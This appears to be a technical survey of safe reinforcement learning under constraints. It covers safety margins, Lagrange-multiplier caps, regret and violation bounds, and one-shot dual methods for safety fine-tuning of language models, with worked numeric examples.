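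Better algorithms can reduce these losses but probably not eliminate them. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lowers the main term to H^2.5 S√(AK)/ζ₀, with the same dependence on slack. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to the linear model, in which features describe the state-action pairs. Its learner runs π₀ only while its estimate of π₀'s safety is too uncertain, which again happens about 1/ζ₀² times, up to a logarithmic factor.

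*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) proves that on some problems any algorithm's regret is at least of order (1 − r₀)/ζ₀², where r₀ is the reward of the known safe action and ζ₀ is the slack. If the slack is as small as 1/√T in a run of T rounds and r₀ is at most one half, regret grows in proportion to T, so the learner makes no real progress. But the constant in this bound is small. For a slack of 0.02 and a safe action whose reward is near zero, the bound is only about 120, so it does not rule out algorithms that wait much less than OptPess-LP.

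The other bound concerns the factor 1/ζ₀ in the main term. Kitamura and colleagues list removing this factor as an open problem, but a theorem by Stradi and colleagues seems to rule that out in the worst case. They construct two single-state problems. An algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T on the first must have regret of at least order √T/ζ on the second.

### Knowing a margin but no safe policy

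The second learner starts without a policy known to be safe, so it cannot avoid violations at first. For this case, Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual, which adjusts a multiplier in every episode. It is optimistic about both reward and safety, so it raises its estimates of each. Its caution comes from tightening the constraint from b to b + εₖ in episode k, where εₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k.

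At first εₖ is larger than any policy's slack, so no policy meets the tightened limit. εₖ falls to half the known margin after on the order of 1/ζ₀² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, and until then the learner can break the real limit many times. Later the tightening makes up for these violations, because the sum of all the εₖ grows at least as fast as the accumulated estimation errors and the multiplier. The net violation therefore stays below a constant that does not depend on K. This constant grows roughly as 1/ζ₀², so tenfold less slack makes it about 100 times larger. The main term of the regret bound is the same as for OptPess-LP.

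An algorithm can have a small net violation and still run many unsafe episodes. OptPess-PrimalDual picks the action that looks best in each state, without randomising, so in the two-policy example it switches between A and B, like the multiplier methods described earlier. If it earns close to the optimal reward over a million episodes, its positive violation is about 100,000, while its net violation stays below its constant bound.

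Stradi and colleagues bound the positive violation instead, and their learner does not need to know the size of the margin. It first searches for a strictly feasible policy. One learning algorithm tries to reduce violations while a second puts weight on the worst-satisfied constraint, and the search stops once the measured slack clearly exceeds the possible error. The learner then uses the mixture of all policies from the search as its safe policy, with an estimated slack of at least half the Slater margin ζ. Violations occur only during the search, but the bound on their total grows as 1/ζ⁴, so a margin ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times larger. A search algorithm with a slightly better regret bound would shorten the search to the order of 1/ζ².

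### Two errors about the safe policy

A designer who gives π₀ to OptPess-LP claims that π₀ is safe and that its slack is ζ₀. An error in the second claim lowers reward but causes no violations. The algorithm runs either π₀, which is safe by assumption, or a policy that passes the pessimistic test, and that test does not use ζ₀. The proof by Liu and colleagues requires only an upper bound on the cost of π₀.

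An error in the first claim is much worse. If π₀ falls short of the limit, then with high probability the lowered estimate will never show a positive slack, and the algorithm will run π₀ and violate the limit in every episode. The data would eventually reveal the problem, but OptPess-LP has no step that reacts to it, so a designer would have to add an alarm.

The table applies the rule in step 3 to the two-policy example.

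| True slack of π₀ | Slack the designer enters | Violations | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | none | shorter wait, but the main regret term doubles |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | none | wait about four times as long |
| 0.2 | 0.4 or more | none | the learner never leaves π₀ |
| −0.05 | any positive number | 0.05 in every episode | the learner never leaves π₀ |

The third row follows because the lowered estimate almost never exceeds the true slack. If the designer enters twice the true slack, the threshold of half the entered value equals the true slack, so the estimate almost never exceeds it.

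An appendix to the paper shows how to learn without knowing the exact slack. The learner runs π₀ repeatedly until the measured slack is at least three times the possible measurement error, then uses the measured slack minus that error as its input. This value is at least half the true slack, so the regret bound keeps its order. The procedure takes at most about 16 log(2K/δ)/(Hζ₀²) trial runs, or roughly 7,600 in the two-policy example. This count looks too low for long episodes, because the total cost of an episode can vary by as much as H, and the standard inequality would then give H²/ζ₀² in place of 1/(Hζ₀²). The dependence on slack is the same in both expressions.

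Measuring the slack this way requires running π₀, so it does not establish whether π₀ is safe. If π₀ has no slack, the trial phase continues until the episodes run out.

In other designs, a wrong margin can cause violations. The algorithm that Stradi and colleagues use when a safe policy is known starts exploring in the first episode. It chooses at random between π₀ and an exploring policy, with the probabilities set so that the mixture is safe even if the exploring policy is as bad as possible. If safety values run from 0 to 1 and A is assumed to have a safety value of 1.0, the learner can explore with probability 0.2, since 0.8 × 1.0 already reaches the limit of 0.8. But if A's true safety value is 0.82 and the exploring policy is B, the mixture has a safety value of 0.776 and violates the limit. OptPess-LP would have collected evidence before exploring, so it is slower but more robust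 to this mistake.

### Barrier methods

OptPess-LP solves a linear program over all states and actions in every episode, which is impractical for large systems. Engineers usually train such systems by gradient ascent, adjusting the policy's parameters a little at a time. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that a method of this kind can also stay safe throughout training. It maximises

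R(π) + η log(S(π) − b),

with a small weight η > 0 and one such logarithm for each limit. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack approaches zero, and so acts as a barrier. Training starts from a known policy with positive slack. The method shortens its steps when the estimated slack is small so that no step jumps over the barrier.

In the roomy two-policy example, a mixture that uses B with probability p has slack 0.2 − 0.4p. The barrier objective is highest at p = 0.5 − η, where the slack is 0.4η. With η = 0.05, the system gives up 0.05 of reward and keeps a slack of 0.02. In the tight version, with safety values of 0.81 and 0.79, the best p and the loss of reward are the same, but the slack is only 0.02η, or 0.001, which is one-twentieth as large.

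A policy close to the limit needs more samples because the gradient of the logarithm divides by the slack, which magnifies any error in measuring the slack. Ni and Kamgarpour's bound on the samples needed for an accurate gradient grows as the inverse fourth power of the slack, so it is 160,000 times as large for a policy twenty times closer to the limit. This is a worst-case figure, and the number of samples actually needed grows more slowly for two policies as similar as these.

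They prove that with high probability the slack never falls below a fixed multiple of η. Getting within about ε of the best reward then takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a leading method that guarantees zero violation only on average. The starting policy's slack does not appear in this rate, but η cannot exceed it, so training requires more samples when the starting slack is smaller than ε.

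The proof also needs an assumption stronger than Slater's condition. Whenever the policy is close to one or more safety limits, some small change to its parameters must improve all of the corresponding safety values at a guaranteed rate. Without this assumption, the policy can drift exponentially close to a limit, where estimating gradients accurately takes an enormous number of samples. In a small grid-world experiment, the method stayed safe without the manual step-size tuning that two rival methods needed. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether all safe exploration requires the extra samples or only their algorithm does.

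### When the best action sits on the limit

Safe linear bandits are a simpler model of the same problem. There is only one state, and an action is a list of d numbers, such as the prices a power company sets for different groups of customers. Reward and safety are both linear in these numbers, with unknown coefficients. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires every action to be safe with high probability. The learner can start safely without any experience, because sufficiently small actions are safe for all coefficients within a known bound.

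The learner first tries random actions from this region. It then picks the most promising action among those that are safe for every set of coefficients still consistent with the data. How well this works depends on the slack of the best allowed action, which Amani and colleagues call Δ. If Δ is positive and known, a first phase on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to certify the best action as safe. Regret then grows as √T over T rounds, as it does without a safety limit.

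If the best action sits exactly on the limit, Δ is zero and the learner can never quite certify it. After T′ rounds of random trials, the certified region still ends about 1/√T′ short of the limit, and the learner loses about that much reward in every later round. The total loss is roughly

T′ + T/√T′,

which is smallest when T′ is of the order T^(2/3). Regret then also grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, and without constants, that is 10,000 in place of 1,000. The same bound applies when Δ is positive but unknown. Amani and colleagues suggest estimating Δ along the way, which helped in simulations, but they prove no better rate for it.

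Δ is zero whenever the constraint binds, which is the normal case. If the T^(2/3) rate were unavoidable, safe learning would be slow on most problems of interest, however much slack other policies had. Amani and colleagues left this question open, and later work found faster methods. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a change to its own algorithm that reduces regret in Amani and colleagues' setting to √T log T. The bandit algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues has regret of order at most d²/ζ₀² + √(d³T)/ζ₀, wherever the best action lies. Its learner keeps collecting data near the actions to be certified, while the 2019 analysis relies on the random trials alone. As a result, a best action on the limit no longer changes how regret grows with T, and the regret bound depends on the slack of the known safe policy.

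## What happens when the margin is misestimated

In OptPess-LP, overstating the safe policy's slack lowers only the reward, because every other policy must still pass a pessimistic test. Methods that adjust a multiplier have no such test, and if the assumed margin is too large, the cap U on the multiplier computed from it may be too low to enforce the limit.

### Too high and too low

In the tight two-policy example, policy A has a safety value of 0.81, policy B has a safety value of 0.79, and the limit is 0.8. B earns a reward of 1 and A earns none. The margin ζ is 0.01, and the optimal multiplier λ* is 50. A trainer who knows ζ gets a cap of 100 on the multiplier, which is high enough to allow λ*.

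Suppose the trainer believes that ζ is 0.1 and sets the cap at 10. Even at the cap, A scores only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while B scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so training selects B in every round. The multiplier climbs to 10 and stays there, and the system stays 0.01 short of the limit. Doubling the cap, as many proofs do, raises it to only 20, still below 50.

A trainer who believes that ζ is 0.001 sets the cap, U, at 1,000. The multiplier can now reach 50, so training can enforce the limit, but the guarantee takes more rounds to apply. Vaswani and colleagues prove that their updates come within e of the best reward and of the limit after about 4U²/e² rounds, when rewards and safety values lie between 0 and 1 and a run lasts one step. The bound requires U to be larger than λ*.

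| Believed ζ | Cap U | Policy preferred at the cap | Rounds in the bound, for e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | B (unsafe) | no guarantee |
| 0.01 | 100 | A (safe) | 40 billion |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | A (safe) | 4 trillion |

The extra rounds achieve nothing in this example. The theorem's step size is about e/2 for either cap, so both runs raise the multiplier to about 50 and keep it there, far below both caps. The trainer with the higher cap runs the same process 100 times as long. If that trainer stops after 40 billion rounds and sets the step size to match, the guaranteed error rises from 0.001 to 0.01, which is the whole margin.

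Overestimating the margin reduces safety, and underestimating it makes training slower. An underestimate can also reduce reward in algorithms that learn while acting, because their regret bounds grow with the cap.

How much harm an overestimate does depends on λ*. In the earlier case with safety values of 0.801 and 0.6, the margin is only 0.001, but λ* is about 5. A trainer who believes that ζ is 0.1 overestimates it a hundredfold, and the cap of 10 still works. The cap fails only when it is below λ*, and even then the shortfall has an upper limit. Let π be a policy that training prefers at the cap. It scores at least as well as the best allowed policy π*, so

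U × (b − S(π)) ≤ R(π) − R(π*) ≤ reward range.

Dividing by U shows that the shortfall at the cap is at most the reward range divided by U, which is the margin the trainer assumed. With an assumed margin of 0.1, the system can miss the limit by up to 0.1. It comes close to this if A's safety value is 0.81 and B's is 0.72, because λ* is then about 11, just above the cap of 10, and the system runs B with a shortfall of 0.08.

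A multiplier that stays at its cap can mean that the margin is smaller than assumed or that no policy meets the limit. Raising the cap helps to tell the two apart. If the multiplier then settles below the new cap, the old cap was too low. If it keeps climbing, either the margin is smaller than even the new cap allows for or no policy meets the limit.

In the full algorithm for strict feasibility, the assumed margin also sets the amount of tightening and the number of samples. Underestimating ζ by a factor of 10 multiplies the samples by 100 and the bound on rounds by 10,000, since that bound grows as 1/ζ⁴. Overestimating it by the same factor gives the algorithm a hundredth of the samples it needs. If the cap is still high enough, the limit holds, because the tightening grows along with the estimation errors. But the tightening is then ten times what it should be, and so is the potential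 loss of reward.

### Measuring the margin first

A trainer who doesn't know ζ can estimate it before training. In an appendix, Vaswani and colleagues describe a search that ignores the reward and looks only for the safest policy:

1. Start with a guess equal to the largest possible total, 1/(1−γ).
2. Draw enough samples to estimate the highest achievable safety value to within the current guess.
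3. Stop if the estimate differs from the limit b by at least nine times the guess, and report the difference as the margin.
4. Otherwise halve the guess and return to step 2.

The factor of nine keeps the error small relative to the margin, so with high probability the estimate is within 20 per cent of ζ. The algorithm needs less accuracy than this because its cap is at least twice the bound on λ*, which leaves room to overestimate ζ by any factor less than two.

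For a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the search halves its guess ten times, to just under 0.001. At that point the measured slack lies between about 0.009 and 0.011, which is more than nine times the guess, so the search stops. Each halving quadruples the samples, so the last stage accounts for about three quarters of the total cost. That total is on the order of

1 / ((1−γ)³ζ²)

simulator calls for each pair of state and action, leaving out constants and logarithms. Training under strict feasibility costs more than this by a factor of 1/((1−γ)²ε²). With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a margin of 1, the search takes about a million calls per pair and training takes 10 billion.

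The search is cheaper because it can tolerate an error of a fixed fraction of ζ, while training needs an accuracy of about ε(1−γ)ζ.

Because an overestimate is the more dangerous error, a cautious trainer can divide the estimate by 1.2 before using it. The resulting value is between two thirds of the true ζ and ζ itself. The cap is then at most 1.5 times as high as necessary, and at a fixed accuracy the bound on rounds is at most 2.25 times as large as with the true ζ.

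### When there may be no slack to measure

If the margin ζ is exactly zero, the search almost certainly never ends. The measured difference from b stays within the current guess, so it never reaches nine times the guess, however often the guess is halved. If the margin is tiny but positive, the search ends, but only after very many samples.

The stopping rule also ignores the sign of the difference. If the safest policy has a safety value of 0.79 and the limit is 0.8, the search stops and returns a margin of 0.01, although no policy meets the limit. This causes no problem in the paper, which assumes that ζ is positive, but a trainer who is unsure of this should check whether the estimate is above or below the limit.

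Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, study whether the margin, which they call Γ, is positive or negative. They point out that existing methods for constrained bandits all assume that some action meets the limits. In their setting, an action is a list of d numbers, and each trial returns a noisy measurement of that action's slack on every limit.

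In each round, the test finds the action that looks safest under the most favourable assumptions consistent with the data. It then picks the limit that this action satisfies least well and adds the measured slack on that limit to a running total. The test stops when the total is further from zero than noise and estimation error could explain. A positive total means some action meets every limit, and a negative total means none does.

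The test takes about d²/Γ² trials on average, and on some problems every reliable test needs on the order of d/Γ². The factor d enters because only one of many directions may be safe, and the tester has to look for it. The factor 1/Γ² would remain even if the tester knew which action is safest, which limit matters, and the size of the margin but not its sign. At Γ = 0 the total never moves clearly away from zero, and with high probability the test gives no answer.

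When the margin is large, the test takes far fewer trials than finding the best action. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of a manager who hires online workers and must keep average quality above a threshold. A few trials with the best workers show that the threshold is achievable. But the most productive team that meets the threshold will include workers whose quality is close to it, and judging those workers takes far longer.

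A trainer who runs out of budget before the search by Vaswani and colleagues finishes still learns from each completed stage that the margin is, with high probability, below ten times that stage's guess. This is an upper bound, but a safe cap requires a lower bound. The trainer can then either accept small violations, in which case the algorithm no longer needs ζ, or relax the limit. If the original limit was achievable, lowering it by 0.05 guarantees a margin of at least 0.05.

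### When conditions change during the run

All of this assumes the margin stays the same. A system that runs for a long time may face new users, new tasks or an opponent, and its safest option may become less safe. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) studies a learner that chooses an action in each of T rounds, then observes its reward, between 0 and 1, and its slack on each limit, between −1 and 1. Both can change arbitrarily from round to round. The limits apply to the net violation over the whole run, which must grow more slowly than T.

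In such a setting, ζ (ρ in the paper) is the largest slack that some fixed, possibly random, choice of action guarantees in every round. It therefore depends on the worst round, which may not have happened yet. A learner that spends its first rounds measuring the slack of its safest action will overestimate ζ if that slack later shrinks. Earlier methods estimated ζ this way, which works only when conditions are stable.

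Even a cap based on the right margin may not be enough. Bernasconi and colleagues show this in an example with three actions and one limit. Each cell gives the reward, then the slack.

| Action | First third | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, ζ | 0, ζ | 0, ζ |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −ζ |
| C | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, −ζ |

The learner plays B in the first third, switches to C when C starts to give reward, and stays with C to the end. The multiplier is 0 for the first two thirds, when nothing violates the limit, and jumps to its cap of 1/ζ for the last third. The learner thus breaks the limit by ζ in every round of the last third, for a total violation of ζT/3.

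Yet the learner has no regret on the combined score (reward plus λ times slack), which is the usual standard for such algorithms. No regret means that its total over the run is at least as high as that of any single action. Let ζ = 0.1 and T = 300,000, so the cap is 10. The learner scores 200,000 in the first two thirds and then loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 in each of the remaining 100,000 rounds, for a total of 100,000. Action A would have scored 0 for 200,000 rounds and then 1 per round, also totaling 100,000. B and C would each have ended at 0.

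The multiplier has no regret either, since it is at its maximum whenever the limit is broken. The learner's lead from switching from B to C offsets what it loses by not switching to A. With a cap of U, two learners without regret can still accumulate a net violation of T/(3U) in this example, so a higher cap reduces the violation but doesn't eliminate it.

(The paper's description of the example gives B and C a shortfall of 1 in the last third. Its proof uses ζ, and the behaviour described here has no regret only with that value.)

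The example proves that having no regret over the whole run does not guarantee safety when conditions change, but it does not prove that any particular algorithm in use would behave as in the example.

### Keeping the multiplier bounded without knowing ζ

The remedy is weak adaptivity, which requires low regret on every interval of rounds. Over the last third, C scores −1 per round and A scores 1, so a learner that stays with C falls behind A by 200,000. An adaptive learner must switch to A soon after the change, regardless of its earlier score.

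Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer developed the idea in *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2024) for advertisers who bid in online auctions with a budget and a target return on investment. They consider it unrealistic to assume that such bidders know the margin beforehand. Bernasconi and colleagues extended the idea to any number of general constraints.

Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm updates the multipliers in the usual way but without a cap, using a step size of order 1/(m√T) when the number of actions is fixed. They prove that, with high probability, the sum of the multipliers never exceeds 13m/ζ, even though the algorithm does not take ζ as an input.

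With one limit, the proof by contradiction goes roughly as follows. Suppose the multiplier climbs from 2/ζ to 12/ζ. Because the steps are small, the climb takes many rounds. In each round, the safe choice scores at least (2/ζ) × ζ = 2. An adaptive learner must do nearly as well over those rounds. Its reward is at most 1 per round, so the rest of its score must come from slack. But slack lowers the multiplier, so the multiplier could not have climbed.

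The learner must also cope with scores whose range it doesn't know in advance, because that range depends on the multiplier. Bernasconi and colleagues require its regret to grow no faster than the square of the range, and an existing bandit algorithm called EXP3-SIX satisfies this. With K actions, the total violation is then at most of the order

(m²/ζ) √(KT),

up to logarithmic factors. The learner no longer needs to know ζ, but a small margin still makes the guarantee weaker.

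Other methods also do not need the value of ζ. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) proves better bounds for its algorithm when a positive margin exists, even if the margin's size is unknown. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) does not require a positive margin.

### How much reward the learner can keep

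If conditions are stable, the algorithm by Bernasconi and colleagues earns nearly as much as the best allowed policy, with a loss of order (m²/ζ²)√(KT). If conditions can change arbitrarily, the guarantee is much weaker. The learner earns at least a share

ζ / (1 + ζ)

of what the best single action would have earned with no limit at all, minus a loss of the same order.

| Margin ζ | Guaranteed share of reward |
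|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1% |

The share comes from a simple mixture. Suppose the learner plays the most rewarding action with probability ζ/(1+ζ) and the safe choice otherwise. In the worst case, the rewarding action misses the limit by 1. The expected slack is then at least

−ζ/(1+ζ) + ζ × 1/(1+ζ) = 0,

so the mixture meets the limit in every round, whatever happens. The learner doesn't have to know this mixture, because low regret ensures that it does about as well.

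No algorithm can guarantee a larger share while its violation grows more slowly than T. (The inequality in the theorem is printed the wrong way round, but the proof is clear.) Bernasconi and colleagues construct two futures with the same first half, in which a risky action earns 1 and exceeds the limit by 1, while a safe action earns 0 and has slack ζ. In one future, the risky action earns nothing in the second half but has slack 1, which makes up for all earlier violations, so the learner should have chosen it every round. In the other, the risky action stays unsafe and the safe action's slack drops almost to zero, so the learner can never make up for a violation.

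The learner can't tell which future it faces. To be safe in the bad future, it can take the risky action in only a share ζ/(1+ζ) of the first half, and those actions provide its only reward in the good future. Early estimates are also misleading in the bad future, because every measurement in the first half shows a slack of ζ while the true margin is close to zero.

The guaranteed share is a worst case over all possible changes, and much more of the reward can be attainable when the problem is stable. In the tight two-policy example, ζ is 0.01, but the best allowed mixture keeps half of B's reward. The guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. With one limit and a best action that earns 1 per round, the guaranteed share outweighs the loss only when T exceeds about K/ζ⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. For three actions, that is 3 million rounds at a margin of 0.1 and 3 trillion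 at 0.01.

*Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same share without multipliers. Its learner keeps optimistic estimates of the constraints and plays only strategies that these estimates allow.

### Budgets combined with other limits

When the only constraint is a budget, the margin is easy to find. A company that may spend an average of 100 euros per round can always spend nothing, which leaves a slack of 100 euros. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) adds other kinds of limits, such as a minimum return on investment. An advertiser who buys no advertisements meets that limit exactly, with no slack. Doing nothing can therefore be safe but useless for bounding the multiplier, and the margin of the whole problem becomes unknown.

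With several limits, a surplus on one can also outweigh a violation of another. Suppose ζ is 0.1 and the multipliers on two limits have reached 2/ζ = 20. The safest action has slack 0.1 on each limit and the maximum reward of 1, so it scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Another action, also with reward 1, violates the first limit by 0.2 but has slack 1 on the second. It scores 1 − 4 + 20 = 17, so the algorithm favors it even though the multiplier on the violated limit is already high. This can't happen when every limit is a budget, because no action has more slack on a budget than doing nothing.

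Such a trade-off ends because the two multipliers move apart. If both actions stay available, each round of violation raises the first multiplier a little and lowers the second by five times as much. When they reach 22.5 and 7.5, both actions score 4, and any further violation makes the safest action score higher. Chiefari and colleagues use this idea to prove that, with high probability, the sum of the multipliers never exceeds 14M/ζ, where M is the total number of budgets and other limits. Only the multiplier updates need to be weakly adaptive, because the learner sees the reward and costs of every action before choosing and can pick the one with the highest combined score.

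The algorithm never exceeds a budget, because it takes no action once any budget is nearly used up. Its total violation of the other limits is at most of order M²√T/ζ, again up to a logarithmic factor. When conditions change arbitrarily, it earns a fraction ζ/(1+ζ) of the best reward, minus a loss of order √T. The best reward is that of a plan that knows all future requests and may choose a different action in every round, but has to respect the limits over the whole run.

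The constants in the violation bound are too large for it to be of direct use. With a margin of 0.1, two limits and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the bound stays above the largest possible violation until the run exceeds 100 billion rounds.

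## Fine-tuning a language model under a safety constraint

Answering a prompt is a short decision problem: the model reads the prompt and writes a response, and then the episode ends. The response affects no later states, and unsafe responses during training harm nobody because they go to scoring software, not users. But each change to the multiplier λ can mean retraining a network with billions of weights. The theorems also usually allow any possible policy, while a network of a given size can represent only some of them.

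### Safe RLHF

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to give the preferred responses higher scores, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, uses two sets of labels. One set records which response is more helpful and trains a reward model. The other records which is more harmful and trains a cost model. With the sign of the cost flipped, so that a higher score means a safer response, the problem is to

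maximise R(π) − β KL(π, π_ref) subject to S(π) ≥ b.

Here π_ref is the reference model, which is the language model before constrained fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty for this drift. The penalty preserves language quality and keeps the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

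Safe RLHF alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, much like the multiplier methods described earlier. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, object that such loops require a lot of computation and are often unstable. The correct change to λ depends on how safe the best model for the current λ would be, but the loop measures the safety of a model that is still being trained. Each update also needs a large batch of new responses.

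### Solving for the multiplier first

Huang and colleagues compute λ before any training and then train the model once. They require the new model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least b. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt reveal only differences in score, so adding a constant to all scores for one prompt fits the annotators' comparisons equally well. Such a shift would affect whether a model meets an absolute limit, but not its improvement over the reference model. A policy's slack is its improvement minus b.

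The guarantees assume Slater's condition but don't require a value for the margin ζ. The KL divergence is convex in the response probabilities, and average reward and safety are linear in them, so the standard convex duality theorem applies directly and gives strong duality.

The drift penalty also makes the best policy for a given λ available as a formula. Let r be a response's reward and h its safety score minus the reference average and the required improvement. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by

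exp((r + λh)/β)

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1 for each prompt. The score of this policy is the dual function d(λ), which also has a closed form:

d(λ) = β · average over prompts of ln( average over reference responses of exp((r + λh)/β) ).

Both averages involve only the reference model's own responses, so a developer can collect and score one batch of them and evaluate d(λ) for any λ without training anything. The slope of d at λ equals the slack of the best policy for that λ, so the minimum is where the slack reaches zero (or at λ = 0, if the limit doesn't bind). The curvature equals the variance of the safety scores under that policy, averaged over prompts and divided by β. It is never negative, so any local minimum of d is also a global minimum.

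### An example with two responses

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The unsafe response earns 1 more reward than the safe one, and β is 0.1. The safety value is the share of responses that are safe, and the limit b is the minimum share required.

At multiplier λ, the formula makes the safe response exp((λ − 1)/0.1) times as likely as the unsafe one. For a share b of safe responses, this ratio has to be b/(1 − b), so

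λ* = 1 + 0.1 ln( b/(1 − b) ).

A model that always gives the safe response has the largest slack, ζ = 1 − b. The last column of the table shows the cap an algorithm would calculate from ζ and the range of possible rewards.

| Required share of safe responses | ζ | λ* | Cap from ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 10.7 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.46 | 107 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.69 | 1,069 |
| 100% | 0 | no finite value | no finite value |

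Each tenfold cut in unsafe responses raises λ* by only 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, but makes the cap ten times larger. The cap is about 1.07/ζ because the objective, reward minus drift penalty, is at most 1, and the always-safe model scores about −0.07. That model earns no reward and incurs a drift penalty of 0.1 × ln 2. When 99 per cent of responses are safe, the cap is more than 70 times λ*.

Almost all of this excess comes from using the full range of the objective. The best allowed model at 99 per cent scores about −0.054, which is 0.0156 more than the always-safe model. Dividing this difference by ζ gives a bound of 1.56, close to the true value of 1.46. This difference isn't available to an algorithm in advance, but the one-shot method needs no bound because it finds λ* by minimising d.

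At 100 per cent, d(λ) keeps falling towards −0.07 as λ grows but never reaches it, because of the drift penalty. Without the penalty, the example would be a linear program, and λ = 1 would be optimal at every requirement, including 100 per cent. With it, each further cut in the unsafe share lowers the objective by more than the last, and the rate of this loss grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Finite CMDPs have a finite optimal multiplier even without slack, but this is no longer guaranteed once the objective includes a drift penalty, so a problem with a limit of zero harm may have no finite optimal multiplier.

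The penalty also helps by making the share of safe responses change smoothly with λ, so a single model can meet the limit. In the earlier examples, the best policy switched abruptly from B to A as λ passed a threshold, and only a mixture could meet the limit. At the 99 per cent requirement, setting λ 0.1 too low raises the unsafe share from 1 to 2.7 per cent, and setting it 0.1 too high lowers that share to 0.4 per cent. This tolerance for error in λ depends on β. With β = 0.01, λ* would be about 1.05, and a multiplier 0.1 below it would make more than 99 per cent of responses unsafe.

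A thin margin also flattens the minimum of d. The curvature there is b(1 − b)/β, which is 0.9 at 90 per cent, 0.1 at 99 per cent and 0.01 at 99.9 per cent. Huang and colleagues bound the number of steps gradient descent needs to find λ*, and the bound is inversely proportional to the curvature near the minimum. Ten times less slack therefore means roughly ten times as many steps. Each step takes little compute, since it changes a single number and reuses the stored scores.

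### The two stages in practice

In the first stage, the reference model generates many responses to each of many prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. A standard optimiser then finds the λ that minimises the estimate of d. In the second stage, the language model trains once on the combined score, reward plus λ times safety.

For the second stage, Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a reinforcement learning loop. They make the pairs artificially by taking two responses to the same prompt and picking the winner at random, with odds that depend on the difference in combined score. A response wins 73 per cent of the time if it scores 1 point higher and 95 per cent of the time if it scores 3 points higher.

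The estimate of λ stabilizes with about 600 prompts, but it is too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict requirements. This could be because the sample understates the slack. The calculation can only reweight sampled responses, so the safest policy it can represent picks the safest sampled response to each prompt. With few responses, that policy is less safe than the safest possible one, and λ has to rise further to meet the same requirement.

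A second version of the method works without reward and cost models. It first trains one model on only the helpfulness labels and another on only the safety labels. It then scores a response by how much its log-probability under each model differs from that under the reference model. This version did slightly worse in tests, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccuracy in these scores.

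The paper also proves that the method tolerates errors in the reward and cost models. The loss of reward is proportional to the error in the reward model, and the shortfall in safety to the error in the cost model. Neither bound contains ζ, although earlier results suggest that it should matter, because the proof also assumes that the best allowed policy still meets the requirement according to the flawed cost model. When the limit binds, this policy meets the true requirement exactly, so even a small underestimate of its safety violates the assumption. The reward lost is then about λ* times the underestimate, and λ* can be large when the margin is thin.

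### How well the predictions held

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7b-reproduced, a model with seven billion weights that gives both harmless and unsafe answers. They took the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and the prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of about 30,000 response pairs with separate human labels for helpfulness and safety. The first stage used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and β was 0.1. Training one model took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

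They chose eight required improvements, from −1.4 points (a model slightly less safe than the reference) to 5.4, and trained a model for each.

| λ | Predicted improvement in safety | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
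| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions are good. Two models were somewhat safer than predicted. For the other six, the prediction lies within the interval, though at λ = 2 it is at the very top, so that model was probably slightly less safe than predicted.

The table also shows diminishing returns. Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.35 adds 1.5 points to the prediction, while raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 adds less than 0.9. The gains shrink as the calculation puts most of its weight on the safest responses in the sample.

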